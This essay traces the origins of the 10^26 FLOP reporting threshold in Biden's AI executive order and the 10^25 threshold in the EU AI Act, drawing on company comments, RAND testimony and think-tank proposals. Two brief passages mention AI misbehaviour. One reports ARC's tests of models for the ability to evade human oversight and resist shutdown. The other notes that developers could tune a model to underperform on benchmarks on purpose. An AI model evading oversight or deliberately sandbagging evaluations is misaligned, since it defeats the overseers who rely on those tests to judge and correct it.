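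The answers are consistent if governments use compute only to identify which models they should be told about and review, and use test results to determine what a developer must do next. Heim and Koessler argued for much the same division in 2024. For the testing stage, Anthropic proposed a risk threshold, which researchers still had to develop. A model below it could go ahead under existing safety standards. If a model exceeded it and the developer's safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.

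Anthropic argued for a stopgap because the tests were still immature. Seven doctoral students and a professor had needed six months to build one benchmark for social bias. Anthropic wrote that many people outside the laboratories wrongly assumed that precise tests already existed for the things policymakers cared about.

Scaling research probably influenced the choice of measure. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two of Anthropic's founders, had been involved with OpenAI's scaling-law work. The comment links its claim that large models are "qualitatively different from smaller models" to a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. That paper contrasts the predictable loss of large models with their unpredictable abilities. This contrast doesn't point to 10^26 in particular, and Anthropic offered no calculation for the number.

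Commerce therefore had the 10^26 figure in writing from Anthropic more than four months before Biden told the department to collect reports on models trained with more compute than that. The duties were also similar. Anthropic wanted confidential notice of large training runs and compulsory outside red-teaming, and the order required companies to report their training plans and red-team results. Anthropic's proposal is stronger circumstantial evidence of influence than a matching number in a journal article, because it went to the department that later ran the scheme. But it was one of more than 1,450 comments, and the figure appears only in its detailed answers, not in its summary of recommendations.

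Anthropic and Anderljung's group were linked through Clark, so either could have taken the number from the other, or both could have heard it from someone else in a small field.

On 25 July Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the subcommittee that had heard Altman. The law firm Akin's summary, *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), says he warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to produce. He recommended securing the AI supply chain and testing the most powerful systems, with government funding for the tests. The summary doesn't mention a compute threshold.

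### Developers that wanted existing regulators

Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" system in its comment to NTIA, which is quoted in Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* NIST would advise the regulators that already covered banking, health care and other industries, and each would oversee AI in its own field. Google thought these regulators would do better than a new agency writing rules for every use at once. Reason, a libertarian magazine, welcomed the comment as a rejection of the licensing scheme that OpenAI and Microsoft had proposed.

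Rules for particular uses of AI don't need a compute threshold. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the bank regulator is equally concerned about unfair decisions whether the model took 10^20 operations to train or 10^26. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, made a similar argument when she testified to senators beside Altman, asking them to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

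Meta made its clearest statement in March 2024, in response to a separate NTIA inquiry about models whose weights anyone can download. Meta (2024) wrote that it was "not dogmatic" about releasing models openly, but that the country would benefit if developers around the world built on American technology. The submission came almost five months after the order, so it can't have influenced the 10^26 threshold.

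Microsoft wanted highly capable models to run only in licensed data centres, with monitoring after release. This plan would have been hard to reconcile with open release, because a company that publishes a model's weights can't control where other people run it. Meta, which published model weights, therefore had more to lose from the plan than Microsoft.

### Scope set by comparison with existing models

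In July the leading developers agreed on two definitions that used neither compute nor a list of dangerous capabilities. On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House to red-team their models, share information about risks with each other and the government, protect unreleased model weights, help outsiders find flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined on 12 September.

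Commitments about particular models applied only to generative models that were overall more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. The text listed GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so the commitments on testing did not apply to any of them. The text also did not specify how to measure whether a new model was "overall more powerful", which in practice left the decision to each company.

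Five days later, and one day after Amodei's testimony, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety (Glenn, 2023, *The need for AGI regulation*). They defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Only organizations that developed and deployed such models could join.

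Both definitions depend on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, a company that built a model stronger than GPT-4 in 2025 would be covered even if many rivals had already done so. If the baseline moves, only a company that passes its rivals would be covered, and one that reached the same level a month later would not.

A compute threshold would have settled these questions. The companies might have preferred to compare models because comparison follows capability more closely, or because it let them judge for themselves. It may also have been the only standard that seven companies with secret compute figures could easily agree on.

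| Source | What decides which models it covers | Compute figure | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's testimony, 16 May | Capability preferred, compute possible | None | Licence and safety tests |
| Microsoft's blueprint, 25 May | Compute at first, capability later | None | Licences for models and data centres |
| Anthropic's comment, June | Compute for registration, tests for stricter duties | 10^26 | Confidential registration and review |
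| OpenAI's comment, 12 June | Future models stronger than those shown to be safe | None | Registration and licence |
| Google's comment, June | No threshold, existing regulators | None | Rules for each industry |
| White House commitments, 21 July | More powerful than GPT-4 and other named models | None | Voluntary testing, security and sharing |
| Amodei's testimony, 25 July | The most powerful systems | None in the summary | Testing |
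| Frontier Model Forum, 26 July | Beyond the most advanced existing models | None | Membership of an industry body |

### Developers and the AI Act

In Europe, developers were still arguing over whether the AI Act should place duties on general models at all. In a 2022 paper, which TIME published in June 2023, OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. That argument supports regulating whoever applies a model to something sensitive, such as hiring, rather than the company that trains it.

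Smith took Microsoft's American plan to Brussels in a keynote on 29 June 2023, fifteen days after the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position, and set out the company's ideas on governing AI in Europe. The published version, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, refers readers to the May blueprint for the global proposals.

The best-known European opponents of rules for general models were Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, and Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly in November that the Act should remain a product-safety law that regulates what people do with AI, and Aleph Alpha also wanted it to regulate uses instead of the underlying technology. The French, German and Italian governments took a similar position that month and proposed codes of conduct for foundation model developers. Press reports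 attributed the governments' position partly to the two companies. Mistral had an obvious channel to the French government through Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was one of its advisers and shareholders.

Neither company had much to fear at first from a threshold of 10^25 operations. In November 2023 Mistral had released one language model, with 7 billion parameters. By the usual formula, training it with 10^25 operations would have taken:

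10^25 ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^14 tokens

That is 240 trillion tokens, about 18 times the amount in the alleged leaks about GPT-4. A high compute tier would have burdened Mistral's American rivals and spared Mistral for the time being, so a company that cared only about its costs that year should have welcomed it. Mistral may have been thinking of the larger models it planned to train, expected officials to lower the threshold later, or believed that regulating models was a mistake.

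### Expertise or self-interest

One explanation for the companies' role is that they knew things governments didn't. Officials who wanted a threshold above the training compute of the largest existing models could ask the companies for figures or rely on outside estimates. Microsoft offered to "share our specialized knowledge" to help governments define the threshold. Anthropic had worked since November 2022 with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities. Based on that work, it wrote that outside auditors still depended heavily on laboratory staff, and it acknowledged that this created conflicts of interest.

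The companies also pointed out weaknesses in the compute measure that a legislator might have missed. But their public documents contain very little of the information that only they had. None of them disclosed how much compute its own models had used or how much it planned to use next. For the threshold itself, Anthropic gave officials a "plausible bar" without showing how it reached the figure. If the companies gave officials better figures, they did so privately.

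The other explanation is that the developers wanted a threshold that would spare their existing products or hold back their competitors. The documents fit the first motive fairly well, since none of these proposals would have put a new registration or licensing duty on a product that the company proposing it was already selling. OpenAI wanted licences for future models, Anthropic's 10^26 FLOP was about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and both July definitions started above the models already on sale.

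There was also a safety argument for setting the threshold at 10^26. Microsoft wrote that ARC had tested GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and had concluded that they lacked it. If existing models were fairly safe, a regulator with limited staff should focus on the next ones. A company protecting its products and an expert giving honest advice could both have recommended 10^26, so we can't infer from the threshold which motive was stronger. ARC's tests covered only some of the dangers that the order later listed, and they provide little evidence about biological weapons.

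The claim that the companies wanted to burden their rivals is weaker for a reporting rule than for a licence. At a 10^26 FLOP threshold, the first companies to report would have been the ones proposing the rule and a few equally rich competitors. Under a licence, a newcomer would have to satisfy a regulator that the established companies had helped to advise, and open release would become difficult. Axios (2024) observed that Microsoft and OpenAI, which largely relied on closed systems, had driven much of Washington's AI debate. It saw NTIA's inquiries as a chance for companies that promoted more open models, such as Meta and Google, to be heard.

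Large companies did not share a single strategy. Google could have afforded a licence as easily as Microsoft, but it opposed a new agency. The White House's order did not require licences, so if OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a barrier to entry, the order did not give them one.

On 8 May 2025 Altman and Smith both appeared before another Senate committee and urged a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a notable shift in posture for some of the industry's leaders, and Fortune (2025) contrasted it with Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency. Critics can cite the shift as a sign of self-interest, because a threshold above every released model burdened the two companies little in 2023, whereas their newest models were reaching it by 2025. But Trump had revoked the order by then and the hearing was about competition with China, so Altman may have changed his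 mind or adapted to a new audience. His 2025 testimony is therefore poor evidence of what he believed in 2023.

Published records don't settle where the 10^26 figure came from, because most of the relevant discussion happened in meetings. Microsoft described some of the promises it made in May as a response to a recent meeting with the White House, and the July commitments came out of talks between the companies and the administration. The final text of those commitments is public, but there is no public record of who suggested defining their scope by comparison with GPT-4. American lobbying reports list the subjects and agencies a company contacted, but not what it asked for. An official could have heard 10^26 from an Anthropic employee, an OpenAI employee or an academic at the same event without any published submission recording it.

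## How 10^26 entered the US executive order

Biden's order gives no reason for the 10^26 figure, and executive orders don't list their authors. The evidence for where the figure came from includes 2023 testimony to Congress, which documents what witnesses proposed at the time. Journalists have also reported on the drafting, and officials have recalled some of it in interviews. The rest is inference from dates and matching numbers.

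### The White House team

Ben Buchanan, the best-known official behind the order, left a post at Georgetown University to join the White House in 2021. He worked on the National Security Council, became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, and ran AI policy from the office of the chief of staff. In December 2024 he described the order as an attempt to make an earlier White House statement of principles more concrete and to regulate with "a light touch", according to *International AI Policy* (2024), a transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He said that the same people had written the administration's various AI documents.

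In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan called the 2020 scaling-laws paper from Dario Amodei and his colleagues probably the strongest technical signal that compute mattered. He said it "put real math behind the intuition" that computing power drove AI performance. GPT-3 followed a few months later, and the two together convinced him and others who were about to join the administration.

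Buchanan's recollection is the most direct evidence that scaling research reached the officials responsible for the order. He gave it five years later, and he now advises Anthropic, the company that Amodei and others from that team founded. But he had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that the US should focus on computing power instead of data, so he didn't invent the view afterwards.

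In the interview he was mainly explaining the administration's October 2022 limits on chip exports to China. He named a small group that had pushed for them, including Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins, and credited senior officials such as Jake Sullivan and Bruce Reed with backing them. This doesn't show that the same group chose 10^26 a year later.

The export controls may still have shaped the order in another way. They also depended on numerical limits, in their case on chip performance, and the administration changed the measure in 2023. Buchanan said he would have liked to use the 2023 measure from the start, and that he would love "mulligans" (second attempts) on the parameters of anything so technical. Because officials had just had to revise one technical limit, they had good reason to let the Commerce Department revise the next one without a new order. This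 connection is an inference, but it fits the text of section 4.2.

At the 2024 event, Buchanan also said that the government understood nuclear weapons, space and the internet, and could shape them, because the Defense Department had paid for much of the early work. Private companies pay for the most advanced AI models, he said, and officials know less about them. He was discussing a national security memorandum from October 2024, but his argument also supports requiring companies to tell the government what they are training. It doesn't indicate how large a training run should be before a company has to report it.

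### RAND's numbers

RAND's public testimony gives the clearest trail for the number itself. On 8 March 2023 its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told a Senate committee that the government should consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. In that statement, Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, suggested no compute threshold. Six weeks later he had one, and by June it was 10^26:

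| Date in 2023 | Source | Computing clusters | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 March | Matheny | Track the hardware, no figure | None |
| 19 April | Matheny | Over 1,000 AI chips | Over 10^27 bit operations |
| 22 June | Matheny | Over 1,000 AI chips | Over 10^26 operations |
| 19 September | Alstott | Over 10,000 advanced AI chips | Over 10^26 operations |
| 30 October | Executive order | Over 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^26 operations |

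The April figure is numerically ten times the June one, but Matheny gave it in bit operations, a different unit that he did not define. If a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, then 10^27 bit operations equal about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations. With 8-bit numbers, the result is 1.25 × 10^26. The June figure may therefore be roughly the April threshold, converted to the more familiar unit and rounded.

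In June, Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to the House science committee that companies report the development or distribution of large clusters, training runs above 10^26 operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters. He spoke about two weeks after the date in the file name of Anthropic's comment to the Commerce Department, and two weeks before Anderljung and colleagues published 10^26 as an example. Alstott and Moës and Ryan made separate proposals in September, so five public proposals had used the number before Biden signed the order.

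Most of these proposals gave little or no reason for the figure. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, gave one in September, when he called models trained with more than 10^26 operations "several times larger than any AI system made before". This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, since the threshold is about 4.8 times that. Alstott wanted developers to do more than report on these models. They would have to protect the models from theft and submit to independent assessments before, during and after training, and the government could hold back an unsafe model. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches.

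### RAND and the drafting

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, relied on that article in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024. According to the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Politico found that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rule. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had admitted, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped draft it.

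RAND has acknowledged helping with the order but disputed the extent of its role. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson said the organization had made initial recommendations for some provisions. In September 2025, a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. These statements are consistent with Politico's report if Alstott and his colleagues did the work and Matheny did not.

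Sella Nevo directed RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies. He told VentureBeat, for *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, that the centre had not been directly involved in the order or even aware of it. He found Politico's tone conspiratorial, since RAND had advised policymakers for decades and "it is literally what we do". He also pointed out that companies had promised to secure their model weights in the White House's voluntary commitments months earlier, so that part of the order had another source.

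Cruz went further than Politico's reported findings and claimed that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony. Anyone can check this claim against the two texts:

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
| --- | --- |
| Make owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check their customers | Required reports on larger clusters, and proposed reports by cloud companies on foreign customers only |
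| Require security against theft for models above 10^26 operations | Required developers to report their security measures, with no minimum standard |
| Require independent assessment of those models, with power to hold them back | Required developers to report their own red-team results, with no power to stop a model |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing comparable in section 4 |
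| Require sellers of gene synthesis to check their customers | Called for a screening framework, backed by conditions on federal research funding |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Covered by the same framework, with no length in the order |

The order covers most of Alstott's subjects, but it often provides only for reporting where he wanted a binding requirement. Cruz, who was attacking the order as a plan to control speech and protect large AI companies, overstated the match with "all six". A weaker version of his claim holds, because the order and the testimony both address clusters, training runs, stolen models and gene synthesis, and both use the figure of 10^26. That overlap could have come from an adviser's draft that officials later softened, or from two groups drawing on the same ideas.

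RAND witnesses publicly proposed 10^26, and the order used it. Politico reported that RAND supplied written drafts for section 4, and RAND has confirmed a narrower version of that claim. It is an inference that one of those drafts contained 10^26, and settling the question would require a dated copy. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail by 27 September 2024.

### People who moved between research and government

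Several of these people had worked together. Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Buchanan ran a project on AI and cybersecurity. Matheny held senior technology posts in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and hired Buchanan from CSET, according to documents obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and other organisations.

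Alstott and Matheny worked together at two White House offices, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, before both went to RAND in 2022. Alstott's title at the council was director for technology and national security, which Buchanan also held at one point. So two of the people who told Congress to use 10^26 had recently worked in the White House on the same subjects as Buchanan, who led its AI policy in 2023.

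The July 2023 paper may also have had a link to the White House. The Teddy Collins whom Buchanan remembered from 2021 is probably Tantum Collins, one of the paper's 24 authors. If so, he had worked with Buchanan on the chip controls. That would have made it easier for the paper to reach the White House, but it isn't evidence that anyone there took a number from it.

Some of the same organisations have financial ties. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and RAND more than $15 million in 2023. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Matheny sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Cruz wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was still a member, but VentureBeat had reported 31 December 2023 as the end of his term.

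Critics see a conflict of interest in these connections. In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Cruz argued that AI companies were influencing Biden's policy from the inside to protect themselves from competition. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had strictly followed the law and ethics requirements and took direction only from the president and his senior aides. The newspaper presented the arrangement critically but acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan's 2020 article fits that explanation because it argued for a focus on compute before Anthropic existed, although CSET already had funding from Open Philanthropy.

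The connections make it likely that the White House would listen to proposals from RAND, CSET or Anthropic. They can't show which proposal the drafters used, because the same people knew most of those who had suggested 10^26. Nevo told VentureBeat that the effective altruism movement was until recently one of the main groups working on AI safety, so people with long experience in the field had probably dealt with it in some way. The movement tries to use evidence to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy is closely tied to it. If Nevo is right, a White House seeking expert advice would often have met people with links to the movement, whether or not the advice was self-interested.

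Later jobs are even weaker evidence, because a job someone took in 2025 reveals little about how they chose a number in 2023. Most of Biden's senior AI staff went on to universities and think tanks, and some joined the AI industry, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*, a survey of 35 former staffers by an outlet critical of the administration.

### Testing the explanations

Five explanations for 10^26 are plausible, and some of them fit together.

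| Explanation | Best evidence | Strength | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It was a line above every existing model | Alstott's reason in September 2023 | Documented for RAND, inferred for the White House | Other numbers would have done the same |
| RAND supplied it | Two testimonies with the number, Politico on the drafts | Proposal documented, drafting reported | The cluster figures don't match |
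| Anthropic supplied it | Its comment to the Commerce Department | Submission documented, use inferred | One of more than 1,450 comments |
| It came from the July 2023 paper | The number appears there as an example | Publication documented, use inferred | Matheny and Anthropic had already used it |
| It stood for a cost of about $100 million | The paper's estimate of the cost | Inferred | The order never mentions cost |

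The drafters may have chosen 10^26 because it was above existing models, and they could have got the number from RAND, Anthropic or the paper. The best reading of the record is probably that a drafter wanted to cover only the next generation of models, asked RAND where that began, and was told 10^26. Alstott gave the Senate the same reason and the same number six weeks before the order came out, and RAND acknowledges that it advised on the order. The White House had also used existing models as the baseline in July, when it agreed with the companies that their testing commitments would apply only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals.

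However, Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute does not explain why the threshold was exactly 10^26. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would also have been above the estimate, and 3 × 10^26 would have left a safer margin. Only a preference for powers of ten explains the exact figure, and several people could have shared that preference.

The paper by Anderljung and colleagues can't be the origin of the 10^26 figure, despite its prominence in later discussions, because two organisations with access to the administration had already recommended it in writing in June. The paper may still have mattered because it gave officials a long published argument for a figure they had seen only in short recommendations. The order's list of dangers also closely resembles the paper's.

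Cost alone explains little about why the order used 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned cost because a high one would spare small developers, but an order aimed at expensive projects could have used a dollar figure. In 2024, California legislators added a $100 million minimum to a bill that already used 10^26. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the minimum made no difference at first because any run of that size already cost more. It would have started to matter once compute became cheaper. The order had no cost minimum, so a company that trained a 10^26 model cheaply would still have had to report it.

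Anthropic's comment reached the right department, and the company had connections to Matheny. But the comment could not have been the source of RAND's general plan, because Matheny had already asked in April for reports on training runs and clusters under the Defense Production Act. At most, it could have prompted him to restate his threshold as 10^26 in June.

### The companion numbers

The order's threshold for computing clusters is much higher than RAND's proposals. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster needs around 100,000 of them to reach 10^20. Matheny had suggested 1,000 chips and Alstott 10,000. If the drafters started from RAND's advice, they raised this threshold at least tenfold. The threshold was also about 13 times the peak speed of the cluster that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, so it too was aimed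 at larger future systems.

The drafters may have set the order's thresholds for models (10^26 operations) and computing clusters (10^20 operations per second) together, since a cluster at its threshold would take one million seconds, a round number, to reach the model threshold at peak speed. At 40% of peak, it would take 29 days. The drafters may have been thinking of machines that could train a reportable model within about a month, but this is only an inference from the arithmetic.

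A company could also train a reportable model on a cluster it did not have to report. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 116 days on 25,000 H100s at 40% of peak performance. The government would learn of the run from the developer's report but might never learn about the cluster itself.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the order's threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower than for other models. Neither RAND witness had suggested a separate threshold for biology, but Alstott had spent much of his testimony on biological risks. He warned that existing models could already help people plan biological attacks and that gene synthesis machines were getting cheaper and more widely available.

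The lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models suggests that the drafters did not see compute as a universal measure of danger. A chatbot trained with that much compute was unremarkable by 2023, but a model trained on protein data with the same compute could be much more useful to someone designing a pathogen. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model required "broad data", and biological sequences are a narrow kind of data, so the drafters seem to have wanted to cover these models even though they fitted the general definition badly.

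### Is the number arbitrary?

Critics made this charge most loudly in 2024, when California's bill would have imposed heavier duties at the same threshold. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" and asked what would happen if curing cancer needed a model of that size, according to *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, a September 2024 Associated Press article carried by ABC News. The article wrongly describes the threshold as a speed in operations per second.

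The cancer example fails as an objection to Biden's order, which did not limit how much computation a company could use. A company could have trained a model to cure cancer with 2 × 10^26 operations after telling the Commerce Department about its plans, security and tests. Horowitz had a stronger point about California's bill, which would have required safety measures as well as reports.

The exact value was arbitrary in the sense that no experiment distinguishes it from nearby values. Under DeepMind's fitted formula, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations should have a loss only about 0.2% lower than one trained with 9 × 10^25, but only the first had to be reported. Any fixed threshold on a gradual trend treats some similar models differently. The approximate level was easier to defend because it was above the compute used to train the models that people had already used and tested,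 and within reach of the largest companies.

According to the Associated Press, the people who wrote these rules accepted that the thresholds were "an imperfect starting point" for separating the best existing models from the next generation. The article names no drafter of Biden's order, so its account is secondhand and general. It quotes Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigned for the California bill, calling the FLOP count "sort of the best thing we have". Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, defended 10^26 itself, writing to Horowitz's firm that the threshold was a clear way to exempt many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. His reasoning is close to Alstott's, but he could speak only for his own bill.

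Sara Hooker of Cohere raised a deeper objection, that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. A different threshold would not answer that objection, though she directed her criticism at thresholds "as currently implemented". Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told the Associated Press that the measure had emerged "in good faith" before the order but was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models.

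### The chance to replace it

The order addressed these criticisms by applying 10^26 only until the Commerce Department set better conditions, which the department would then update regularly. The text therefore supports the claim that the number was a starting point, but it is harder to say whether officials would have replaced it.

On 11 September 2024, ten months after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system. The bureau had surveyed developers in January. It could have changed the order's thresholds in the proposal, but it kept 10^26 operations for training runs and 10^20 operations per second for clusters.

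The bureau justified the system by the needs of national defence, such as knowing which models the defence industry could use. These are reasons to collect information from leading AI companies, but they would apply equally well to a threshold of 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 FLOP. They also differ a little from the order's emphasis on dangerous capabilities, because a defence planner has reason to ask about a powerful model even if it is safe.

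Keeping the 10^26 threshold for a year was defensible as a way to watch the newest models, since public estimates still put no released model above it. It would have been harder to defend as a measure of danger, because algorithmic progress was lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Trump revoked the order four months after Commerce proposed its rule and before the rule was final, so the interim threshold was never replaced.

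## How 10^25 entered the EU AI Act

The threshold in the EU text fell from 10^26 to 10^25 operations late in the drafting. On 28 November 2023, the Council presidency sent national ambassadors a draft that presumed high capabilities in models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. A draft dated 6 December, the day the final negotiations began, has 10^25. Neither draft includes a reason for its figure. The best clues are in the disputes and proposals of the preceding months and the Commission's later statements.

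### A law about uses

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters. It placed no duties on training a large model. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Risto Uuk (2026) recalls that his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, warned about this gap in a public consultation in August 2021.

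*Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces how the member states, negotiating in the Council, began to fill the gap under successive presidencies. Slovenia added an article under which the Act covered general-purpose AI only when someone sold or used it for a purpose the Act already covered. France proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk systems, and the Czech presidency wanted such AI to meet every high-risk requirement. All three versions still applied rules according to how the AI was used, and none mentioned the size of a model.

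Parliament went further by adding Article 28b, which placed duties directly on providers of foundation models. Its committees agreed a text on 11 May 2023 (Inside Privacy, *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, 2023), and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June.

Parliament's text had two provisions on compute. Providers would have to describe the computing power and training time used for each model in their technical documentation. A new AI Office would "record and monitor known instances of large training runs" and issue guidelines, updated from time to time, on how much training made a run large. More than four months before Biden signed his order, Parliament had therefore accepted that regulators should track compute. But its text gave no figure for a large run and would have placed no extra duties on developers whose runs counted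 as large.

A stricter class for the most powerful models probably appeared after Parliament's vote. Kohn and van Neerven, writing in 2023 while the talks were under way, reported that Parliament's position imposed the same duties on all foundation models regardless of risk, and that Parliament gave this up in October. Uuk describes the position as "a dedicated tiered regime for foundation models", which may refer to the few additional duties it placed on generative models.

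### Proposals for a stricter tier

Rules for every foundation model alarmed small developers, and limiting the stricter rules to a few very capable models was a way to spare them. Guillem Bas, who wrote to EU policymakers for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, credited two publications with winning the idea some support.

Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, argued in *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 post on the OECD's AI policy site, that a law limited to particular uses was "too static for AI made in 2023". He added that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so only a few large technology firms, or start-ups they financed, were likely to build the most sophisticated models.

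The more detailed plan came from Nicolas Moës and Frank Ryan on 27 September 2023. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) divided the field into three tiers, with duties that grew at each step:

| Tier | Providers at the time |
| --- | --- |
| Generative AI systems built on other models | More than 400 |
| Type-I general-purpose models | About 14 |
| Type-II general-purpose models, the cutting edge | About 10 |

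Six companies were in both of the upper tiers, so the rules for general-purpose models would have applied to about 18 companies. Moës and Ryan wanted to separate the tiers by how general a model's capabilities were, which they thought predicted its risk "quite well". Since nobody could measure generality reliably, they proposed training compute as an approximation. Regulators would update the measure and replace it when a better one became available.

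Later writers attribute three compute figures to Moës and Ryan, 10^21, 10^23 and 10^26, none of which is the Act's 10^25.

### Bas's 10^24

Bas made his proposal twice. In *RCG Position Paper*, written for the negotiators, Bas (2023) suggested an initial threshold of 10^24 operations. Epoch's database then had seven models above that level. For the definition of a frontier model, he referred readers to the appendix by Anderljung and colleagues, which gives 10^26 as an example. He had read the same research as the people who proposed 10^26, but his threshold was a hundred times lower.

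His second paper, the research note on defining highly capable AI, came out after Biden signed the order. It kept 10^24 but counted "about ten" models from seven organisations. (The note dates the count to September 2024, evidently a slip for 2023.) Bas listed nine of them, with Epoch's estimates:

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 |
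| PaLM 2 | Google | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| Falcon 180B | TII (United Arab Emirates) | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Minerva | Google | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Ernie 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 1.0 × 10^24 |

Bas chose 10^24 because he wanted a threshold low enough to include every cutting-edge model that might pose significant risks, with a margin for improvements made after training. Lowering it to 10^23 would have added about twenty more models and made the threshold harder to enforce. Some of those models were open-source projects such as BLOOM, which probably couldn't have afforded the requirements he had in mind.

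Like Heim and Koessler later, he expected some changes to lower the right threshold and others to raise it. Better algorithms would lower it, and he cited forthcoming work by Epoch researchers which found that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every 5 to 13 months. A tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings, so at those rates, sometime between spring 2025 and summer 2027, a model trained with 10^24 operations would match a late-2023 model trained with 10^25.

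For this reason Bas advised legislators to put a definition in the law instead of a number. It would define a very capable foundation model as one that could do many things well because its developer had put a great deal of compute or other resources into training it. The Commission would set the benchmarks and thresholds in implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under the supervision of the member states. Bas thought benchmark scores could eventually supplement compute, but advised against using them yet because they were hard to standardise, models quickly reached top marks, and developers could tune a model to do badly on purpose.

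### Whether to put the criteria in the law

Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, proposed a category of "very capable" foundation models in mid-October, and the idea had broad support at the negotiating session of 24 October, according to Euractiv reports that Bas cited. People familiar with the talks said the aim was to address concerns about models such as GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups, according to a report carried by Gulf News. The negotiators had not yet put the plan in writing.

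European policymakers were likely considering a compute criterion before the American order came out. In an October paper, Google (2023) told policymakers that any extra tier should depend on what a model could do in tests, "not compute, user number or training data". Google would hardly have rejected those three measures by name if nobody had been proposing them, though the paper doesn't show that anyone had a figure in mind.

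The presidency's written draft of 5 November left the criteria for the most powerful models to the Commission, which would have to define them in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act taking effect. This was close to what Bas had advised. Parliament objected that such an important decision belonged in the Act itself. According to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, answered with a paper containing four preliminary criteria with "firm thresholds". The article does not give the numbers.

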